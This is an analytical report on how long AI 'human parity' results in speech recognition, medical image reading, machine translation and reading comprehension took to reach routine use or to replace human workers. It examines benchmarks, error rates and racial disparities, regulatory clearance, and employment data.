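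Adoption then sped up. The Permanente Medical Group in California began offering its doctors a similar tool in October 2023, and more than 3,000 of them used it within ten weeks. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, about a fifth of US doctors said they used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes. If a fifth counts as routine use, the lag was about eight years, and slightly longer for visit notes alone.

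Restaurants have had a harder time with speech recognition. McDonald's tested automated ordering at more than 100 US drive-throughs with technology from IBM, then ended the trial in 2024 after customers posted videos of wrong orders. A drive-through has traffic noise, a distant microphone and passengers talking over the driver. In October 2016 Microsoft had named background noise, varied accents and telling speakers apart as unsolved problems, and in August 2017 it added distant microphones to the list.

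### Error rates in everyday conversations

Switchboard is easier than most of the conversations that firms want to transcribe, because it records each caller on a separate channel and covers general topics. Szymański and colleagues tested three leading commercial systems on 50 real call-centre conversations about subjects such as insurance and travel bookings. Their error rates ranged from 16.5% to 19.2%, compared with 10% to 12% on Switchboard and 16% to 19% on CallHome. The call-centre conversations were about as hard as CallHome, where IBM's transcribers had kept a wide lead over software. The researchers worked mainly at Avaya, which sells call-centre technology. For legal reasons they could not publish the recordings or name the systems, so nobody else can repeat the test.

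Error rates have been higher for medical conversations. In *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021), they were between 30% and 38% on therapy sessions. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested four systems on home-care nurses talking with their patients. Amazon's general service was the most accurate, with an average error rate of 59% and a median of 39%. OpenAI's widely used Whisper had a median of 84%.

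Part of this error came from crediting correct words to the wrong speaker, especially in fast exchanges. Amazon's service had an error rate of 86% on remarks of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. A reader might find the transcript more intelligible than these rates suggest, but in a medical record it matters whether the patient or the nurse said "no pain". The tools that write visit notes can tolerate some errors because a note needs only the main points and the doctor is supposed to check it.

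Newer systems do very well on clean recordings but less consistently on others. McGuire tested five current services on recordings of people telling a picture story in English, their second language. The best service got about 6% of words wrong, counting any words it added in the total. *CASPER* (2025) reports an error rate of 31% for the largest version of Whisper on two hours of spontaneous conversation.

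### Black and white speakers

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by speaker age, gender and clip length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%. Even its rate for white speakers was about three times the 5.1% Microsoft had announced for Switchboard in 2017.

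The gap between Black and white speakers is wider for unusable transcripts than for average error rates. Koenecke and colleagues counted a transcript as unusable if more than half its words were wrong. By that standard, transcripts were unusable for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

The two sets of interviews came from different projects and parts of the country, so recording quality or subject matter could have caused some of the difference. The team therefore compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and found an equally large gap. This suggests that the cause was pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. Error rates were also higher in clips with more features of African American English. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, their median error rate was 20%, close to the white speakers'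 rate.

A smaller test of four commercial systems as they stood in 2022 found a narrower gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported an average error of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. Each group had four speakers, who read words from a list, so the test is too small and too unlike conversation to show that the gap had shrunk.

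*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on recent models. It tested nine freely available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Black users of this model would see fewer mistakes than with most of the others, but three times as many as white users. In Koenecke's interviews the ratio was just under two. These figures suggest that the gap has narrowed as a difference but widened as a ratio, though the comparison is uncertain because one study used interviews and the other used read sentences.

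Larger models don't reliably fix the problem. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two features of the dialect: dropping the last consonant of a word like "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the extra error from each feature did not consistently shrink. Training on the dialect can help. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers retrained a system on recordings that software had identified as African American English, which cut the relative gap by 38.9%.

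Second-language accents show a similar pattern. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent shrank reliably on only two of the eight. A customer therefore can't assume that a newer release will be better for every accent, although the best system available each year may still have improved, because some of those tested were built mainly to cover more languages. For example, Ginjala and colleagues tested three versions of Whisper and found that the largest did worse on Indian accents than the smallest. The largest sometimes produced fluent text that nobody had said, or repeated one phrase over and over.

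Usage figures do not measure these problems. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel that the technology was not made for them. Many changed how they spoke in order to be understood, but they would still be counted as users.

### Paid transcription

According to prices that Faria and colleagues collected, Microsoft's service cost about 1/38 as much as Rev's human transcribers in 2022. It also made slightly fewer errors on Switchboard. Customers therefore had little reason to pay a person to transcribe a clear recording of two people on separate channels, unless an error would be expensive.

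However, much automatic transcription replaces no one. Few people ever paid someone to transcribe a routine meeting or caption a home video, and in paid work, software often writes the first draft and a person corrects it. For example, the linguists who built the collection of recordings that Scott and colleagues used ran the interviews through Microsoft's speech recognition, then checked every transcript by hand. This reduces the hours of human work per recording, but it doesn't meet the definition of substitution because a person still goes over the whole text.

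The effect of speech recognition on jobs is hard to isolate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of medical transcriptionists to fall, partly because speech recognition lets each of them handle more recordings. But medical transcription was also moving to cheaper countries before 2016, and electronic records let doctors type notes themselves. Where a person still checks the full transcript, substitution is not yet complete, and the lag is already more than ten years.

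## Medical image reading after the 2016 and 2017 results

Medical software has to pass more stages than a photo app. A regulator must first allow its sale (called clearance here, whatever the legal route). A hospital or clinic must then buy it before routine use or substitution can begin. A product can stay at any of these stages for years.

In November 2016, Google researchers claimed that their AI matched doctors at detecting diabetic eye disease, and a Stanford University team made the same claim for pneumonia a year later. Both teams took convolutional networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and retrained them on medical images.

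### Google's test on eye photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment can prevent most of the blindness it causes, so guidelines recommend regular checks. In many screening programmes a technician photographs the retina and a trained reader decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained their system on 128,175 photographs that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. They tested it on 9,963 photographs from US screening sites and 1,748 from French hospitals. Eight ophthalmologists graded the US photographs and seven graded the French ones, and the majority verdict counted as the right answer. The team had picked these doctors because they were the most consistent when they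 graded the same photograph twice, so the human baseline was strong.

On the US photographs, at the setting meant for screening, the algorithm flagged 97.5% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and passed 93.4% of healthy eyes (its specificity). At a stricter setting, chosen to match the doctors' specificity, its sensitivity was 90.3% and its specificity was 98.1%. Google's announcement of the same day, *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* (Peng and Gulshan, 2016), described the algorithm as on par with ophthalmologists.

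In the US test set, 7.8% of the clear photographs showed disease serious enough for a referral. In 1,000 such photographs, the screening setting would catch 76 of the 78 serious cases and raise about 61 false alarms. Nearly half of the referrals would therefore be unnecessary, and that is acceptable if specialists have time for them.

The majority verdict is a weak standard for judging the algorithm. All eight doctors agreed on only 19.6% of the US photographs that needed a referral, and a test against it cannot show whether the algorithm finds signs that most doctors overlook. The main result also leaves out 1,158 US photographs, about 12%, that were too unclear to grade. When the team counted unclear photographs as needing a referral, as a clinic might, specificity at the screening setting fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. Gulshan and colleagues added that the algorithm looked only for diabetic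 damage and could not replace a full eye examination.

### From clearance to use in eye screening

Software had already taken over part of the grading of eye photographs about five years before the parity claim. Scotland's national screening programme adopted automated triage in 2011, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. In this kind of triage, the software sets aside photographs without visible disease and people grade the rest. The software of that period was much less accurate than Google's. One early system that Gulshan and colleagues cite had a sensitivity of 86.2% and a specificity of 76.8%.

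In the United States, the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image was IDx-DR, made by a different company, IDx (Reuters, *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease*, 2018). In a trial of 900 patients at primary care clinics, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2018) permitted its sale on 11 April 2018. IDx had finished the trial in 2017, so its work must have been well advanced when Google published. The 16 months between Google's publication and the FDA's decision therefore do not measure how long it takes to turn a parity result into a product.

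The FDA also limited use to adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It required the software to give no result for blurred or badly lit photographs and to refer those patients to an eye specialist.

Payment took longer. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association first supported this kind of AI examination in its 2020 standards of care. The organisation that rates US health plans then began counting AI examinations towards a plan's score. A billing code specific to AI retinal screening followed in January 2021.

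| Step | Date | Lag from the November 2016 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Automated triage in Scotland | 2011 | −5 to −6 years |
| US clearance of IDx-DR | April 2018 | 1.4 years |
| Support in US standards of diabetes care | 2020 | About 3 years |
| US billing code | January 2021 | 4.1 years |
| Routine use in the US | Not reached by the end of 2023 | More than 7 years |

Researchers also used the billing code to count how many patients received AI screening. OT's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024) reports on a search of US patient records from 2019 to 2023. Only 4.2% of patients with diabetes had any eye imaging in those records, and 2.2% of those imaged had AI screening. Sylvia (2024), in *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*, reports that 3,440 of nearly 5 million patients had AI screening. The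 yearly rate of AI screening rose only slightly, from 58.0 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients with diabetes.

The records must have missed many eye examinations, because a majority of Americans with diabetes have one each year. AI's 2.2% share of patients with recorded imaging is therefore a better measure of its use than its share of all patients, but it is also tiny. More than 80% of the AI-screened patients were in the South, which suggests that a few health systems accounted for much of the use. The researchers who did the count attributed the low use to cost, lack of awareness, the difficulty of fitting the software into clinics' systems, and the need for the FDA to approve software for particular cameras.

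*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) gives a wider count, though its data also stop at 2023. It covers 11 kinds of AI software that US doctors can bill for, including retinal screening. Of about 16 million adults with commercial insurance, 8,272 had received any of them. Yearly uses rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but one product type, which estimates blood flow from heart scans, made up 75% of the total. Insurance claims miss software that a hospital buys and uses without a separate charge, so they undercount AI in radiology in particular. Retinal screening has its own billing code, so the undercount is less likely to explain its low figures.

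More recent evidence on eye screening is mostly about purchases. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's statement that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, but this figure doesn't show how many patients each clinic screens. Robeznieks (2025) reports in *Sutter Health's use of AI-enabled cameras gets eye-opening results* that Sutter Health, a large Californian hospital group, was still running a three-month pilot of AI cameras at six sites in 2024. By 2026 the FDA had cleared three systems. Even so, by 2023 the lag to routine use in the US had already exceeded the three to five years that the 2026 International AI Safety Report gives for health AI.

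The software can be useful even where few people use it. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial of young people with diabetes in which everyone offered an AI eye check during an ordinary clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. In this setting the software mainly adds examinations that would not otherwise have happened, so its use can grow without taking work from specialists.

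Countries with national screening programmes can adopt AI at scale more easily because one buyer can decide for everyone. Singapore uses an AI system nationally, with people still grading some of the photographs. England, which screens about 2.2 million people a year, has relied on up to three human graders per patient. Researchers there tested eight systems with European approval on 201,438 routine screening visits. The systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases at the most dangerous stage, compared with 96.4% for the first human grader, but they also wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease. Retinal Physician estimates that the best system would spare graders 1.7 million visits a year and the worst 572,000, a threefold difference between products that detected the most dangerous disease at similar rates.

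### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Google's algorithm compared even better with working graders than it had with ophthalmologists in 2016. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. A panel of retina specialists determined the correct answers. The algorithm caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the programme's graders caught 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%.

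In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses at 11 Thai clinics as they began to use the system. Over the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to judge. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses were frustrated when the software rejected pictures in which they thought the retina was visible. Under the study's rules, a rejected patient had to see a specialist, so someone with healthy eyes could lose a day's work and have to travel a long way. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because the system sent each photograph away for analysis.

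Patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for an ophthalmologist's assessment, but the algorithm could give them a result in minutes. A later Thai trial found that it matched retina specialists in live screening, but Retinal Physician reports that between 8% and 39% of images still failed the quality check. Poor lighting and slow connections limited how many patients could benefit.

### The pneumonia claim

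Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues reported in *CheXNet* (2017) that their network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. They trained it on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 X-rays without any information about the patients.

The team compared readers by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of a reader's pneumonia labels that are right) with recall (the share of pneumonia cases that the reader finds):

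F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CheXNet scored 0.435, above the four radiologists' average of 0.387 but slightly below the best radiologist's 0.442. Kubota (2017) nonetheless wrote in the university's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, that the algorithm beat expert radiologists working alone.

The test had no independent answer key. The team scored each reader against each of the other four, treating the other reader's labels as the truth, and averaged the results. The radiologists' scores therefore depended partly on how well they agreed with CheXNet. F1 is the same whichever of two readers is treated as the truth, so the published averages imply that the average F1 between two radiologists was about 0.37, compared with 0.435 between a radiologist and CheXNet. The test established that CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more,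 on average, than they agreed with each other. A reader who avoids unusual judgements will score well on this measure, whether or not the diagnoses are correct.

Practical Patient Care reports a more basic objection from radiologists. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms, examination and tests, and the X-ray is only one part of the evidence. The human participants in the comparison did not have the other evidence they normally use.

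The training labels were also poor. Software had extracted them from old radiology reports, which often leave out findings the doctor already knows. The radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 X-rays for each label in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). Of those labelled as pneumonia, 60% could plausibly show it, and 50% did by a standard closer to clinical practice. In 80% of the X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung, the patient had already been treated with a chest drain. A network trained on such X-rays could learn to recognise the drain, which would not help find patients who still need one.

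*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) reported a better test. It compared a successor to CheXNet with nine radiologists, three of them still in training, and used the majority verdict of three other chest specialists as the correct answer. The network did better than the radiologists on one of the 14 conditions, worse on three and about the same on the other ten, with no significant difference on pneumonia. Its largest shortfall was on emphysema, a lung disease. Oakden-Rayner had found that 86% of the emphysema labels referred to air trapped under the skin, a different condition with a similar name, which probably explains much of that result. The network read the 420 X-rays in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took four hours on average. On this evidence, the network can fairly be described as comparable to radiologists on most findings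 at one hospital, which moves the date of parity to November 2018.

### Chest X-ray tools at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from some hospital systems and tested them on others. Accuracy was significantly lower at the new hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was far more common at one system, a network could raise its score by identifying where an X-ray came from, which would not help at other hospitals.

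The 2016 and 2017 results came from research models. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease, Pneumothorax, and Pleural Effusion* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared four commercial tools with radiologists in Denmark. The X-rays came from 2,040 patients at four hospitals, and about a third of the patients had at least one of the three conditions. The radiologists' readings came from reports that 72 of them had written during their normal work. Specialists who could also consult other scans decided which conditions each patient had.

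The tools found 72% to 91% of cases of airspace disease, which includes pneumonia, and 63% to 90% of collapsed lungs. But they raised many more false alarms than the radiologists. When a tool reported a collapsed lung, it was right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the radiologists. The tools' reports of airspace disease were wrong five or six times out of ten. The tools did worse when an X-ray showed several problems at once or when the abnormality was small.

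The radiologists had the patient's history and earlier scans and the tools did not, so the study is a poor measure of how accurately each reads a single image. It is still a good test of whether a hospital could use these tools to write its reports. Six years after CheXNet, a hospital could not have done so for patients like these without many more false alarms.

### Clearance and use in radiology

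By 5 December 2025 the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. More than three quarters of them, over 1,000, were for radiology. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found registered trials for 0.3% of the radiology tools, or about three.

FDA clearance of software that assists a doctor does not show that it reads images as well as a radiologist. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that the FDA treats such software differently from software that reads alone. The maker only has to show that it performs as well as a tool already on the market. In 2024, 38% of the cleared models whose makers stated the number of test sites had been tested on data from a single hospital, although accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at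 other hospitals.

Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use AI. If use by about half of radiologists counts as routine, the lag from CheXNet was roughly seven years. But the 48% figure doesn't distinguish occasional use from all-day use, and most tools look for one finding in one type of scan. Products for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the models but cover a minority of the scans that US radiologists read. Measured by the share of scans, AI use is probably not yet routine. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

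Computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software, spread widely without matching radiologists. The FDA approved it in 1998 for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. From 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. The payment seems to have mattered more than accuracy in getting radiologists to use the software. The billing code for retinal screening didn't have that effect in its first three years, perhaps because clinics had to buy a camera and take on a new task, while radiologists were already reading mammograms.

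Very little software reads scans alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays that it rates as clearly normal and leaves the others to radiologists. The approval lets it replace radiologists only on the easiest part of their work. According to Works in Progress, US regulators and insurers have been more reluctant, and some malpractice policies cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed. The FDA has allowed IDx-DR and its competitors to work alone, but they read eye photographs, which radiologists don't read.

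### Hinton's forecast

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in autumn 2026.

Demand for radiologists grew in the meantime. Works in Progress reports that US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over that decade, so the real increase was nearer 10%. The collapse in demand that Hinton assumed in his advice did not happen, though these figures cannot show what would have happened without AI.

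Hinton was arguably just early. Most tools in use are narrow, and a single model that read every kind of scan would remove much of the inconvenience of using separate ones. Makers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so the products in hospitals are older than the best systems available. Some reading work has already begun to disappear. In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A Swedish trial by Lång and colleagues, with more than 80,000 women, used AI to choose which mammograms needed a second reader. Interim results published in 2023 showed 44% fewer readings and no drop in cancers found. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

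The argument that he was wrong starts from the fact that radiologists do more than read images. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The share is probably higher for radiologists who do not teach or carry out procedures, but few only read images. Faster reading can also lead to more images to read. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, one hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more on CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Works in Progress, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

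Hinton's advice was bad even if his forecast eventually comes true. A doctor who ignored it and started radiology training in 2016 would have qualified in the early 2020s, during a shortage, and a hospital system that followed it would now have even more vacancies. His forecast about accuracy came true for some findings on some tests, but the Danish comparison shows that it had not come true for ordinary chest X-rays by 2023. Whether AI will eventually replace radiologists is still open, and if it does, the lag from CheXNet will be at least nine years. If Hinton was right but early, the number of human readings per scan should fall well before the number of radiologists does. The Swedish trial shows that this is possible in breast screening, where each scan normally had a second reader.

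## Translation and reading comprehension after the 2018 claims

Translation software and search engines don't need a regulator's approval, so companies can release an improvement as soon as it works. In early 2018, researchers claimed to have matched humans at two tasks that these products already performed. In January, Alibaba and Microsoft reported scores just above the human score on a reading comprehension test. In March, Microsoft said its software translated Chinese news as well as professional translators. By then, Google Translate had more than 500 million users, and Google's search engine had been quoting answers from web pages for four years.

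### How Microsoft defined parity in translation

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used human ratings to measure translation quality. A sentence can have many good translations, so scoring software against a single correct version would penalise it for choosing different words. Bilingual crowdworkers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately each English translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese sentence. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of the software's translations and those of human ones. A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large.

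Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018) announced the result on 14 March. The sentences came from a 2017 contest for translation systems.

| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
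| The contest's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft Translator, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between Microsoft's system and the professional translators was not significant. However, parity defined as no significant difference is easier to reach with fewer ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each translation gets n ratings, the averages of two equally good translations will differ by less than 1.96 × 20 × √(2/n) points 95% of the time. That is 5.5 points if n is 100 and 1.3 points if n is 1,800. Microsoft collected at least 1,827 ratings for each row of the table, so a large gap would very likely have been significant. These ratings are less informative than 1,827 independent ones, though, because nearly the same people rated the same sentences in three rounds. Three more rounds on other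 sentences also found no significant difference.

Using a different human translation as the baseline could have changed the date of parity. Raters found the contest's human translation no better than the output of Sogou's software, so by that baseline software had already reached parity in 2017. Hassan and colleagues knew that the contest's translation contained errors and ordered a new one, which made their target harder. They also limited their claim to Chinese-to-English news and wrote that parity did not mean a translation without mistakes.

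### Whole articles and original Chinese

Microsoft's raters had judged single sentences in random order. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) investigated whether this hid some of the software's mistakes. The researchers hired professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translation and a professional human translation, both for isolated sentences and for whole news articles. Some translators compared the translations with the Chinese text to judge accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

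| | Preferred the software | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Excluding ties, 104 of 178 judgements about the accuracy of whole articles favoured the human translation. If the translators had no preference, the expected number would be 89, with a standard deviation of √178/2, or about 6.7. The result was more than two standard deviations higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For single sentences, 86 of 189 judgements favoured the human translation, which is well within the range of chance and agrees with Microsoft's finding.

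Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could translate the same term differently within an article. In a story about an app, the human translator used "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the software used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice the inconsistency.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found that half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test came from English news that the contest's organisers had paid people to translate into Chinese. Microsoft's software was therefore translating them back into English. Translators tend to simplify, and the sentences first written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary, by 13% on one measure. Five bilingual evaluators ranked the human translations significantly higher than the software's for sentences first written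 in Chinese. For sentences first written in English, they ranked the software slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about 5 points out of 100 higher than the machine translation, a significant difference when they analysed those sentences separately. This is stronger evidence against the parity claim than a new experiment with different raters and rules, because it uses the same crowdworkers' ratings of the same single sentences.

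Two of the five evaluators were professional translators, and they saw a much wider gap between the human and machine translations than the other three, who were language-technology researchers. The professionals also agreed with each other more often. People without training in translation may overlook subtle mistakes, but comparing two people with three is weak evidence of this.

The two groups of critics then collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual researcher who did not know which translation was which checked 150 sentences for mistakes. Microsoft's translation had at least one mistake in 118 sentences, compared with 81 for the professional translation. Microsoft's system chose wrong words far more often than the human translator and put words in the wrong order in 17 sentences,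 compared with one for the human.

A new translation from another agency had mistakes in 103 sentences. An editor had heavily polished its English and lost some of the meaning. Professional translators found no significant difference in accuracy between this translation and the one from Microsoft's software, even when they read whole articles. A firm that would otherwise have used this agency might therefore have considered the software equally accurate, though the software's English still read worse.

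The same objections applied to other languages. In the 2018 contest, a system translating English into Czech received better ratings than the human translation. In 2019 the organisers used only text first written in the source language and let raters see whole documents, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system. By the standard of professional readers judging complete articles, software had therefore not reached parity in 2018. Later language models can translate an entire article at once, which removes one cause of the mistakes these critics found.

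### From the research system to the product

Microsoft's research system scored 13 points higher than the product the company was selling at the time, but it was too slow to sell. Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (2019) describes it as a heavyweight combination of techniques that was unsuitable for real-time translation.

The engineers solved this by training a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". Human translations, the usual training data, vary in style and contain many errors. The teacher's translations are more regular, so a simpler network can learn to reproduce them. To save time, the student could then choose only the most likely word at each step, where the teacher compared many possible continuations of the sentence. According to Microsoft, this worked with almost no loss of quality.

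The product also had to handle details that matter more to customers than to people rating news translations, such as distinguishing the word "us" from the country "US" in text with irregular capitals, and writing 1,234,000 as 12,34,000 in Hindi and 1.234.000 in German. The company had to train models for more than 20 language pairs, so it could not spend weeks of computing on each one as it had for the parity result.

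| Product | Date | Lag from the March 2018 claim |
|---|---|---|
| AltaVista's Babel Fish (free translation on the web) | December 1997 | −20.3 years |
| Google Translate | April 2006 | −11.9 years |
| Neural networks in Google Translate, Chinese to English | September 2016 | −1.5 years |
| First parts of the parity research in Microsoft Translator | November 2018 | 0.7 years |
| New models as Microsoft Translator's default, nine languages | June 2019 | 1.3 years |

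Microsoft (2018) reported quality gains of up to 11% from the November 2018 release, which covered Chinese and German. Microsoft released improved models for seven more languages in June 2019 and for another eight that November. The 15 months from the parity claim to the June release are a fair measure of how long the engineering took, because the same company was turning a specific research result into a product, but they are a poor guide to when people could first use machine translation.

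Routine use also came before parity. Google's 2016 figure of 500 million users was about one in seven of the world's internet users at the time. If that counts as routine use, the lag was about minus two years. As with YouTube's captions, most users would otherwise have had no translation, and a traveller reading a menu can cope with an awkward sentence.

### Translators' work up to 2026

Software had also entered paid translation before the parity claim. Hassan and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers hired to translate often ran the text through an online service, with or without correcting the result. Professional agencies openly sold the same method as post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. In the Microsoft test, post-edited Google Translate output scored 67.3, close to the 68.5 for translation from scratch, while Google's uncorrected output scored 54.1. An agency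 could therefore save much of the typing and deliver nearly the same quality, but only if a person went over the text.

Post-editing, like correcting a machine's transcript, does not fully replace the human worker but can reduce the hours of paid work. In 2025, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local job markets in the United States and reported that translators' employment had grown more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without machine translation the country would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Much of that period came before the parity claim.

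The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has also lowered its forecast of job growth for interpreters and translators, from 18% between 2016 and 2026 to 2% between 2023 and 2033. The figures include interpreters, who work with speech, so they are only a rough guide to jobs in written translation.

In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The sample may not be representative, because the union's members mostly translate books and those who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. Still, the result is notable because literary translation is among the hardest kinds to automate.

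Some customers now publish unchecked machine translations, for example in product listings and customer reviews. Many of these texts would have gone untranslated before, so only some of this use replaces human translation. Customers commonly still pay a person to translate or revise contracts, medical documents and books. Across paid translation as a whole, machines had not fully replaced human translators by December 2026, a lag of more than 8.7 years.

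### How SQuAD scores an answer

The January 2018 reading claim used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected its 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions while looking at a paragraph and highlighted the answer in it. Every answer is an unbroken span of the paragraph, so a system only has to choose where it begins and ends. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from the phrase "falls under gravity" in the paragraph.

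SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a crowdworker gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It uses the same formula as the pneumonia test, but here precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the crowdworker's answer, and recall is the share of the crowdworker's words that appear in the system's answer. If a system answers "monsoon trough" and the crowdworker chose "movement of the monsoon trough", precision is 1 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is 67% and exact match is zero.

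Alibaba's system scored 82.440% on exact match and Microsoft's 82.650%, compared with 82.304% for people, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). On a test of roughly 10,000 questions, those leads come to about 14 and 35 questions. Neither system had passed people on F1. Stanford's leaderboard shows that no system did until 26 September 2018, more than eight months later.

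| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.304% | 91.221% |
| Google and Carnegie Mellon University, March 2018 | 83.877% | 89.737% |
| Microsoft, 26 September 2018 | 85.954% | 91.677% |
| Google's BERT, October 2018 | 87.433% | 93.160% |

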